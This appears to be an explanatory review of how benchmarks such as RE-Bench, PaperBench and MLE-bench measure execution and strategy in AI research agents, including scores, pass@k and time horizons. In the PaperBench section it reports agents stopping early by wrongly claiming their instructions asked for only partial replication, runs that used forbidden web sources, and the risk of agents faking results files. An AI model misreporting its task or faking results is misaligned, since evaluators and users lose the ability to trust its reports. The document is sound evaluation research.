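# Execution and Strategy Skills in AI Research-Agent Benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

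## What these benchmarks ask of an agent, and where execution ends and strategy begins

A research agent is a computer program that uses a language model to do experimental work on its own. The model writes code, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes the next piece of code. This cycle goes on for hours or days. Since 2024 several groups have published benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) that measure how well such agents do research in machine learning, the field that produces language models. An agent that did this work well could speed up AI development, so AI companies track the ability in their safety policies. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) propose their benchmark, *PaperBench*, as a measure for the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

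Research takes at least two skills, execution and strategy. Execution means carrying out a chosen piece of work correctly, including writing and running the code, finding bugs, and tuning settings. Strategy means deciding what to try and in what order, what evidence would settle the question, and when to change course or stop. Someone can have one skill without the other, as when a good engineer can get almost any experiment to run but chooses poor experiments.

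### The research loop

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, defines an agent as a language model with tools that determines the order of its own steps. In research, those steps form a loop, which *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as repeated rounds in which the agent proposes a direction, implements the change, observes the result and decides how to proceed. An eight-hour task may include as few as two rounds or as many as fifty.

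In each round, the agent makes a proposal, turns it into working code and a trustworthy measurement, and decides what to do next. The middle step is execution, and the other two are strategy. Roughly, execution is following an instruction that could be given to a competent engineer, and strategy is working out what that instruction should be.

Li and colleagues divide the loop into "Solution Framing" (choosing a direction), "Execution" (delivering a valid result), and "Feedback Control" (using results in later decisions). Most writers use only two parts, execution and strategy. Solution Framing and Feedback Control both count as strategy in that division, although an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

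### An example with a small model

Suppose an agent has eight hours to raise the accuracy of a small language model on school maths problems. It receives a training script, 20,000 problems with worked solutions, one graphics processor (GPU), and a scoring program. The program has a quick check of 200 questions and a slow check of 1,000, which takes twenty minutes. One training run takes ninety minutes. The agent's grade depends on a separate set of questions that it never sees.

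| Clock | What the agent does | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Chooses to score the untouched model before changing anything; it gets 54% on the quick check | Strategy |
| 0:15 | Reads fifty of the worked solutions, notices that some reach a wrong answer, and chooses to clean the data before trying anything else | Strategy |
| 0:40 | Writes a filter for wrong solutions; the first version also throws out every answer that contains a comma, and the agent fixes it | Execution |
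| 1:10 | Starts training, runs out of memory, halves the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at once) and restarts | Execution |
| 2:40 | Gets 57% on the quick check, and chooses to put both the old and the new model through the slow check before believing it | Strategy |
| 3:20 | Sees 54% against 55%, drops data cleaning as the main idea, and decides to train the model on its own correct solutions instead | Strategy |
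| 3:30 | Writes the code that collects those solutions, and trains on them | Execution |
| 5:50 | Has 61% on the slow check; tries three learning rates (how far each training step moves the model) in half-hour runs | Border |
| 7:20 | Judges that no further full run would finish, and stops | Strategy |
| 7:25 | Saves the best model in the required format | Execution |

The choice at 2:40 is the easiest to miss. A score near 54% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a three-point gain may be luck. On 1,000 questions the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Any competent programmer can do that calculation, but it takes strategy to think of doing it and then give up forty minutes of an eight-hour budget for a better measurement. Li and colleagues describe a real run in which the agent skipped this step. While selecting training data, it trusted a 50-question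 check with a standard error of about 0.07. An early rise from 0.48 to 0.52 looked like progress, and the agent spent roughly eight rounds chasing it.

Two other agents on the same maths task could both finish at 55% for different reasons. One writes flawless code but spends the full eight hours cleaning data, so it lacks strategy. The other moves to the better idea at 3:20, but a bug makes its script discard most of the correct solutions, so it lacks execution. A benchmark that records only the final score cannot distinguish these two failures unless its designers have made the task depend on only one of the skills.

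The invented task is close to real ones. In one real task, which Li and colleagues reproduce in full, the agent has eight hours and one GPU to improve a model's answers to maths questions with pictures. It may edit two files. Its local check covers only 20 maths questions and 10 general ones, while the final grade is based on 100. The grade drops to zero if the model loses more than 10% of its general accuracy.

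### Why tuning lies on the border

Tuning means adjusting hyperparameters, the numbers that a researcher fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate. Each trial is execution, since the agent only has to change a number, run the script and read the score. It can write a short program that does this all night. But someone had to decide that the learning rate was worth an hour and a half at 5:50, and which three values to try. Those decisions matter a good deal when there is time for only three trials, but hardly at all when there is time for hundreds, because the search will then find a decent value anyway.

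The same setting can also count as execution in one task and strategy in another. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent new machine-learning methods. It fixes the settings that all methods share, such as the batch size and the number of passes over the data, so that an agent cannot win by training for longer. It leaves open the settings that define a method. In a task about optimizers (the algorithms that update a model's weights), for example, agents may change the learning-rate schedule because it is part of the invention.

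A workable convention is to count tuning as execution once the agent knows what it is tuning and has a score to tune against, and to count the decision to tune, rather than try something else, as strategy. Li and colleagues take a similar view when they sort finished solutions by type. They put solutions that change only constants in a separate category, "param-tune", however many constants the agent has changed.

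### Verifiers, rubrics and scaffolds

The simplest way to mark an agent's work is with a verifier, a program that scores a submission against a fixed measure. RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) uses verifiers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists RE-Bench's seven tasks. In one, the agent must make a training script run faster without changing its behaviour, and the score is the logarithm of the time the script takes on 1,000 examples. In another, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) and must restore as much of the model's performance as it can.

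Much research can't be judged by a single number, so Starace and colleagues use a rubric, a tree of graded requirements. The root is a broad requirement, such as reproducing a paper's core contributions. It splits into progressively narrower requirements, ending in ones that a judge can mark pass or fail. Each requirement has a weight, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose a rubric has two branches, weighted 2 and 1. A submission that passes three of four equally weighted requirements in the first branch and none in the second scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 50%.

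Each end point in PaperBench checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran as it should, or whether its output matches the paper's finding. Starace and colleagues call the second check "Execution", a much narrower sense of the word than the one above. A language model grades the submissions because a human expert needs tens of hours for each one.

The scaffold is the software around the model: the tools, memory, prompts and control loop. Kwa and colleagues treat an agent as a model plus its scaffold, a distinction that matters because some of an agent's strategy can be built into its scaffold. The main scaffold in PaperBench gives the model a command line, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a file reader, and runs until the model ends the attempt or time runs out. Starace and colleagues built a second version in which the model cannot end early. In that version, the people who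 wrote the loop, rather than the model, decide when to stop, which is a strategic decision by the definition above.

Some scaffolds go further and decide for the model whether to keep working. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, compares two general tool-using scaffolds with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle-style problems. AIDE runs a tree search that keeps earlier solutions as branches, prompts the model to improve on them, and continues until 24 hours have passed or it has produced 500 attempts.

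### Average and best-of-k scores

The same agent can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next, so evaluators run each task several times and combine the scores. The average shows what a user should expect from a single run. Best-of-k, the highest score among k runs, shows what the agent can reach if a user runs it k times and keeps the best result. Li and colleagues give every model three runs per task and report both the average and the best score.

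Where the outcome is pass or fail, as with a Kaggle medal, the matching measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Chan and colleagues estimate it from a larger pool. If an agent has made n runs at a competition and c of them won a medal, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. The fraction is the probability that all k runs drawn from the pool are failures. Chan and colleagues then average over competitions. An agent that wins a medal in 2 runs out of 10 has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 78%.

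A best-of-k score can overstate what an agent achieves on its own, because the benchmark's grader picks the winning run using the hidden answers. This matters little when the task is to make code run faster, since a user can time the runs and pick the fastest. But when the task is to write a convincing research paper, picking the good attempt is a large part of the difficulty, and the agent gets credit for a judgement it never made. Comparisons with people need similar care. Starace and colleagues score their human participants by the best of three attempts at each paper and their agents by the average of three, which favours the humans.

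### What each benchmark supplies

The table shows what the agent starts with in five designs. The last, the shadow evaluation, comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In it, an agent gets the research question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the agent's work.

| Benchmark | Question | Metric | Method | Running feedback | Human comparison |
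|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Yes: seven engineering problems | Yes | No | Yes: a scoring function on most tasks | Experts with eight hours per task, AI tools allowed |
| MLE-bench | Yes: 75 Kaggle competitions | Yes | No | Only whether the submission file is valid | The original competition's leaderboard |
| PaperBench | Yes: 20 published papers to rebuild | No: the agent never sees the rubric | Yes: the paper, plus clarifications from its authors | No | People with or studying for machine-learning PhDs, on a few of the papers |
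| MLS-Bench | Yes: 140 tasks, each on one component | Yes | No, but complete code for at least three known methods | Yes: visible test scores, within a test budget | The scores of those known methods |
| Shadow evaluation | Yes: the question of an unpublished paper | No | No | Comments and ratings from AI reviewers, but no verifier | The paper's authors, as graders |

The more of a task the designers specify, the fewer decisions the agent has to make and the less strategy the benchmark can test. When they supply a metric, the agent doesn't have to decide what counts as an improvement. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring constrains the form of solutions to their own tasks, which tends to make the tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgements. When the designers supply a method, the agent doesn't have to choose an approach. An agent that replicates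 a published paper already knows which experiments were worth running. It mostly has to decide what to prioritize, because the rubric gives more weight to the central results and the agent has to guess which those are.

An agent with running feedback can check its score after every change, so it can often get by on trial and error, keeping whatever raises the score. Kirgis and colleagues call this hill-climbing and argue that it cannot help an agent choose a set of hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question. MLE-bench is a middle case. Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time, whereas the agent learns only whether its submission file is valid. To know how well it is doing, it has to hold back some of the training data and build its own test, a small piece of strategy that RE-Bench mostly does not require.

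MLS-Bench leaves the method open and fixes nearly everything else. For each task, Lyu and colleagues let the agent edit just enough of the code to implement every strong known method. The agent must therefore come up with an idea, but it does not choose which part of the system to work on.

All five designs supply the research question. Choosing which problem to spend the next six months on is perhaps the most strategic decision a researcher makes, and an agent could do well on every benchmark in the table without having to make it.

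Giving the agent less also has drawbacks. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier is cheap, repeatable and objective. Their own method takes days of an expert's time per paper, and they could cover only two papers. Failures are also harder to diagnose, which Lyu and colleagues criticize in benchmarks that run from the first idea to the finished manuscript and give as one reason for restricting the agent to a single component. A weak paper after six days may result from a bad choice on the first day or a bug on the fourth, and Kirgis and colleagues had to read the agents' logs to find out which.

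## RE-Bench: agents and human experts as the hours increase

RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues in late 2024, found that research agents outperform human experts over a couple of hours, but experts overtake them when both have longer. It has seven tasks, called environments, each of which should take an expert about eight hours. The goal in each is to improve a single score as much as possible before time runs out.

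Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. According to Kwa and colleagues, who later reused these attempts, the experts came from a pool of contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and were told to get the best score they could rather than reach a target. The experts also had AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised the human scores, so the comparison is between agents and experts with AI assistance.

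With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The environments measure different things, several of them as logarithms, so their scores are converted to a common scale, and the size of these ratios depends on where zero is set on that scale.

The 32-hour figure can't establish that agents execute well but lack strategy, though this may be true. The usual interpretation is that people adapt over a long attempt and agents do not. On this account, an expert notices by the third hour that the first idea has stopped producing gains and changes plan, while the agent keeps refining it, so the expert's score keeps rising after the agent's has levelled off.

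### What the 32 hours consist of

Every human attempt in RE-Bench stopped at eight hours, and the 32-hour human figure pools separate attempts. The 71 attempts came from 61 people, so at most ten were anyone's second try, and the attempts in a pool mostly came from different people. The 32-hour figure is therefore something like the best result of four experts who worked independently.

METR, the organization behind RE-Bench, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, 32 pooled hours are an eight-hour task done four times.

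All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the widening gap between 8 and 32 hours cannot come from people adapting over a longer attempt. The experts' two-hour scores presumably come from partway through those attempts, so learning on the job could explain some of their improvement between two and eight hours.

### How spread alone can produce the gap

Suppose that in some environment a human expert has a 75% chance of picking a mediocre approach and scoring 0.2, and a 25% chance of picking a good one and scoring 1.4, for an average of 0.5. An agent scores 0.42 or 0.48 with equal chance, for an average of 0.45. Neither learns anything from one attempt to the next.

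Four expert attempts have a 0.68 chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of including at least one good one, so their expected best score is 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.68, or 1.02. The same calculation for the agent gives 0.48.

| Attempts pooled | Total hours | Expected best, experts | Expected best, agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 2.7 |

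These invented numbers reproduce the published pattern, in which experts score slightly higher than agents at 8 hours and twice as high at 32. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of k attempts is μ + c·σ, where c depends only on k (0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four). Taking the best of four attempts therefore raises each group's expected score by about one of its own standard deviations. As the number of attempts grows, the gap in points widens if the experts' scores have the larger spread and stays the same if the spreads are equal.

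The experts' results probably varied more than those of a single agent, because the experts were dozens of different people, whereas every run of an agent uses the same model. Kwa and colleagues say that their contractors' skills varied significantly, that they could not always match people to suitable tasks, and that some people gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. A few poor attempts barely lower a best-of-k score, and one excellent attempt counts in full.

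Still, the example shows only that spread could explain the result, not that it did in RE-Bench. Part of the spread may also be strategy. If one expert in four chooses the right approach, that expert has made a good strategic decision, and pooling four people gives four chances to make one. The pooled figure cannot show whether anyone made a better decision at hour 20 because of something learned at hour 6.

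### Rival explanations

An agent would gain little from pooling its retries if they were nearly identical, and four runs of one model with one prompt may well open with the same idea. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that agents' retries are similar, though it tested games rather than research tasks. College students and agents played unfamiliar games over repeated episodes, and the study measured how similar each episode's actions were to those of the one before. The average similarity was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the strongest human players. After a poor episode, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

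These are games, though, and the players could learn from earlier episodes, which isn't possible across separate RE-Bench runs. The strongest agent also beat the best human in two of the games. If the main problem is that runs are too similar, it may be fairly easy to fix. A user could tell each run to try a different approach, although the strategy would then come from the user.

Speed best explains the early part of the curve. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and having less to look up. People start slowly. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at their tasks, they found that the contractors spent over a quarter of their time refreshing their memory of things they needed to know. An expert who spends the first ninety minutes reading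 has done thirty minutes of work after two hours and six and a half hours of work after eight, which is thirteen times as much work in four times as long. Such an expert could trail an agent badly at two hours and be level with it at eight without being any better at strategy.

The effect of limited context is harder to assess. A long run produces more text than a language model can take in at once, and Kwa and colleagues' basic scaffold had only very simple ways of keeping the input within the limit. An agent that has lost the record of a failed experiment may run it again, which looks like bad strategy in the logs but is caused by the scaffold's memory. Lost records could make an agent's score level off within a single long run, but they cannot explain why four short runs add so little, because each short run starts with an empty record.

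The direct evidence for weak strategy comes from failed runs. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, by their main cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

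"Abandoning" includes submitting an answer without checking it. Abandoning and poor planning are both failures of strategy, and together they account for 22 of o1's 32 failures. The older model's most common fault, running the same broken command repeatedly, had almost disappeared. But the sample covers METR's whole set of tasks, most of them much shorter than RE-Bench's. Kwa and colleagues also warn that o1's failures came from harder tasks, since it had solved the easier ones. Weak strategy is therefore a plausible cause of the RE-Bench result, but the table doesn't show that it was the cause.

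### Returns to time within one run

A proper test of the usual reading requires tracking a score through a single long attempt, which few studies do. In a 36-hour run reported by Starace and colleagues, o1 led people at first but fell behind after 24 hours. This fits the usual reading, but it was one run by one model from 2024. Kwa and colleagues also plotted success against the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an agent could spend. Every model did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the maximum. Agents also left budgets unused in the six-day projects of Kirgis and colleagues.

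*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, compares 135 submissions by nine agents on 15 papers. Submissions that took longer tended to meet fewer of the rubric's requirements, but this may be because the slow agents were weaker. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean that the slower of two submissions more often did worse, the result was −0.31, with an interval from −0.45 to −0.17. The slowest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, took a median of 19.5 hours and met 53% of the requirements. The next slowest, GLM-5.3, took a median of 13.9 hours and met 45%. Both shares were among the lowest. Because the comparison is mostly between different agents, it doesn't show how the same agent would do with more or fewer hours.

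An experiment in *AutoDataBench* (2026) does hold the agent fixed, and its result is the opposite. In this benchmark, an agent writes tasks for another model, and part of its score depends on getting their difficulty right. The researchers ran one agent, kimi-k3, on 24 tasks, and its score rose from 0.184 with a 45-minute limit to 0.541 with a 180-minute limit. The extra time helped most with setting difficulty, which the agent could not work out by reasoning. It had to draft a task, run the target model on it, see how often the model passed, and adjust.

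That is learning from results within a run, which agents cannot do according to the usual interpretation. This is an easy form of such learning, since each test returns a number and the next step is to make the task harder or easier. The two runs also differed in other ways, and three hours is much shorter than 32. Even so, an agent tested only at 45 minutes would have looked much less capable than it was, and a short time limit can make a capable agent seem unable to adapt.

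### Later models on the same environments

The agents in the original comparison are now two years old. Kwa and colleagues ran newer agents on RE-Bench in 2025, usually about eight times per task. They counted a run as a success if it matched the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours.

| Model | Success rate on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 5% |
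| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | 11% |
| o1 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% |
| o4-mini | 27% |
| o3 | 40% |

OpenAI's o3 therefore matched the average eight-hour expert in two runs out of five. This is closer to parity than that rate suggests, because the pass mark is an average, which a few very high scores can raise above what most experts achieve. In the invented example above, only a quarter of the experts would pass.

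The pass mark also affects the low figures. The invented agent's average was 90% of the experts' average, yet it would never have passed, because its scores clustered just under the line. A similar effect may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did poorly on RE-Bench, though it solved 58% of the tasks in METR's other main suite. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their wider analysis with partial credit, that model's estimated ability roughly doubled. They preferred the pass mark for their main results because reaching half marks on average is easier than matching a person half the time.

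Developers also run RE-Bench before they release models. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than the Gemini 2.5 models, but its combined score is still "substantially below the alert threshold", the level at which Google would expect a model to be nearing dangerous ability in AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported a further gain in machine-learning research for Gemini 3.1 Pro but judged it too inconsistent to reach the threshold. A model with a high best score and a low average would fit that description, and a best-of-k score would overstate its typical performance.

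### Time horizons

METR now reports progress mainly as a time horizon, which combines RE-Bench with many shorter tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In Kwa and colleagues' version, the odds of success on a task that takes people t hours are

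(h / t)^β,

where h is the model's horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. With β at 1, the odds are simply the horizon divided by the length of the task.

Every RE-Bench environment counts as an eight-hour task, so the formula can roughly predict a model's success rate from its horizon. For o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, it predicts success in about 8% of runs, and the observed rate was 7%. For o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, it predicts about 19%, but the observed rate was 40%. A horizon averages over many kinds of task, so a model can be much better at one kind than its horizon suggests.

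The time horizons METR estimates have grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) published estimates on a larger set of tasks: 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

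A 16-hour horizon would imply success on an eight-hour task about two times in three. So the claim that agents fall behind experts at eight hours was narrowly true of the best agents in 2024 but probably does not hold for the best agents of 2026, at least on tasks that a verifier can score. The direction of this change matters more than the exact horizon, which is uncertain. METR (2026) later estimated that correcting errors in the human times might cut the newest models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. In an earlier note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) had cautioned that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The same note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision.

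METR defines a horizon by the difficulty of the task, not by how long an agent can usefully keep working, and an agent may finish a "16-hour" task in a fraction of that time. A horizon also doesn't separate strategy from execution. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of real-world messiness, such as unclear goals or irreversible mistakes, and the average was 3.2 out of 16. They estimated that writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. On the larger of the two suites they rated, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

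### Human help inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, has the best recent figures on messier work. It covers tasks that the company's research staff give to coding agents. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

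Those tasks take no more time than a RE-Bench environment, and METR's newest time horizons are much longer. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's tasks come from real projects, where the goal may shift and much of the background is unwritten. OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR bases its task lengths on contractors' times, so if OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, its four-hour task could be several days' work by METR's measure.

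OpenAI's figure can easily be misread as a measure of weak strategy, because the published rate counts all researcher interventions alike, whatever the reason, such as the agent choosing a poor experiment, lacking a file or misreading a request. OpenAI also classified what its agents write by type of research work and found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share. That share would be small even if agents did all the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

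## PaperBench and other tests of rebuilding published experiments

In RE-Bench, an agent tries to improve a score, which it can check at any time on most tasks. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce the results of a research paper, writing all the code itself, with no score to check. When Starace and colleagues ran the benchmark in 2025, agents wrote a lot of plausible code but got very little of it to run and give the right numbers. Agents have since improved a lot at replication, but the highest recent scores come from a version of the test in which nobody runs the code.

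### From paper to score

All 20 papers were selected as talks or "spotlights" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues left out papers that need several linked computers, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human volunteers, as well as papers too vague to rebuild from the text. They approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write a rubric.

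The agent receives the paper and an addendum from its authors that clears up ambiguities. It then has up to 12 hours on a computer with one GPU to produce a folder of code, including a master script that must regenerate every result. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code. A program searched the logs for forbidden web addresses, and 10 of the 646 runs scored zero for using them.

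The benchmark's software then copies the folder to a fresh machine and runs the script there for up to 12 hours. Without this step, an agent could type the paper's numbers into a results file and appear to have reproduced them. The step also catches code that worked only because the agent had installed a package by hand. The agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. These papers take an expert several days or more to replicate, so many of the scripts probably crashed or left out the main experiments.

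Finally, a language model marks the folder against the paper's rubric. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 end points between them, of three types:

| Type | What the judge decides | What the judge reads besides the documentation and master script | End points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Whether running the script made a particular thing happen | Source code and the log of the rerun | 4,076 |
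| Result Match | Whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper | The log and the files that the rerun produced | 566 |

The counts are a poor measure of each type's share of the score, because end points are weighted and every paper counts equally, including one that has 1,815 of the Execution end points.

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to train a model and compares it with an old one. Its rubric might have three branches:

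| Branch | End point | Type | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 3) | Training objective written (1) | Code Development | Yes |
| | Data preparation written (1) | Code Development | Yes |
| | Learning-rate schedule written (1) | Code Development | No |
| Main comparison (weight 4) | Comparison written (1) | Code Development | Yes |
| | Comparison ran on every dataset (1) | Execution | No |
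| | New method beats the old one (2) | Result Match | No |
| Extra test (weight 1) | Test written (1) | Code Development | Yes |
| | Test ran (1) | Execution | No |

The branches score 2/3, 1/4 and 1/2. The whole submission therefore scores (3 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2) / 8, or 44%, even though none of its experiments ran.

A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the rerun and grades only the Code Development end points. In the example, the branches would then score 2/3, 1 and 1, and the same submission would get 88%. For the full test, Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by o1 costs about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for grading, which Code-Dev reduces to $10. They describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of the full score. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

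### What agents scored in 2025

The updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored between 2.6% and 6.0%. The scores are averages over three runs per paper.

Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning also attempted a few of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The scores by type of end point are more informative than the totals:

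| Agent or group | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made to continue | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o1, free to stop | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, made to continue | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, made to continue for 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
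| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Nearly all of the agents' credit came from writing code that looked correct. On Code-Dev, which grades only that, o1 scored 43.4%. Human participants did much better at getting experiments to run, but they also matched few of the papers' results, so a low Result Match score partly reflects the difficulty of the task.

Starace and colleagues conclude that the models write plenty of code but fail to integrate, test and run it, which is a failure of execution. They also say that every agent failed to work out how best to use its limited time, which is a failure of strategy. The scores fit both explanations. An agent that spends eleven of its twelve hours writing code and one running it will do badly on Execution and Result Match end points, however well it programs. A small mistake can also lose all of those points. A submission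 without a master script gets zero on every one, and a script that fails on its first line would presumably do no better.

The two accounts do agree that the agents could write sensible multi-step plans but did not carry them out.

### Making the agent continue

In the main experiment, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early. Some claimed to have finished, and others said they had hit a problem they could not solve. Many justified stopping by wrongly claiming that their instructions had asked for only a partial replication.

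The second scaffold prevents the model from stopping and tells it at each turn to take only the next step. With it, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the scaffold changes two things at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra hours. Starace and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have outscored them if the only change had been removing its option to stop.

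All of o1's gain was in Code Development, where its score more than doubled, from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its Execution score stayed at about 5%, so with more time o1 wrote more code but still rarely got it to run. Deciding when to stop is part of strategy, so the gain suggests that poor strategy had been holding o1 back, but only in writing code.

Another remedy is to let software decide when a result counts as finished. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow that splits a paper into separate targets. The agent must record evidence for each target and pass checks before marking it as matched, and its final message alone is not enough. In effect, the workflow supplies some of the judgement that o1 lacked.

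### The course of a long attempt

In the 36-hour run in which people overtook it, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. Human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still reading the paper, and then kept rising. Extending o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its overall score by 1.6 points. It wrote no more correct code in the extra 24 hours, though slightly more of its code ran.

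Unlike the pooled attempts behind RE-Bench's 32-hour figure, these are people working on one paper for up to 48 hours, so the curve does show what people gain from staying with a problem. It still flatters them in several ways:

- The participants chose papers that they felt most confident about replicating.
- After one week, only the best of the three people on each paper continued.
- They worked part-time over a four-week window, and could think about the problem between sessions without recording any hours.

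When the record of a run exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages, so lost records as well as weak strategy may have hurt the agent's performance.

### Why the rubric cannot reward a choice of method

Each paper's rubric describes what its authors did. One item, for a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), requires a network that sorts its reward values into exactly 32 bins. An agent that used 64 bins would lose the point even if it reported good evidence that they worked better. It would lose many more points if it reached the paper's conclusion through a different experiment that needed less compute.

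PaperBench tests replication, which is a reasonable aim, but this means it can't measure whether an agent chooses good methods. Each paper omits its authors' dead ends, and the addendum settles most of the smaller choices that the paper leaves open.

The agent still has to plan, since it must guess which results carry the most weight and leave enough time to run its code. To credit an approach that the original paper did not use, someone has to judge the research on its merits, as experts do in the shadow evaluations covered later.

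### How far to trust the judge

An expert grader would cost an estimated $1,200 per attempt, compared with $66 for the model judge, o3-mini. The judge grades each of the rubric's lowest-level criteria separately, using the paper and up to ten of the most relevant submitted files.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge by grading partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The judge's F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing and 0.84 for o1, a much more expensive judge. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the judge's passes that the human grader also passed, and R (recall) is the share of the human grader's passes that the judge also passed.

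The judge's F1 was 0.94 on Result Match end points, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. It was least reliable on the type that earns agents nearly all their credit and is the only type in Code-Dev. That is to be expected, since it is hard to tell whether code works just by reading it.

Some scores limit how lenient the judge can have been. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 5.0% on Code Development, so the judge can't have passed much more than one in twenty of the requirements that the model failed to meet. Submissions from weak models were probably thin, though, and missing functions are easy to spot. Code that looks complete but contains a subtle mistake is harder to judge, and stronger agents produce more of it.

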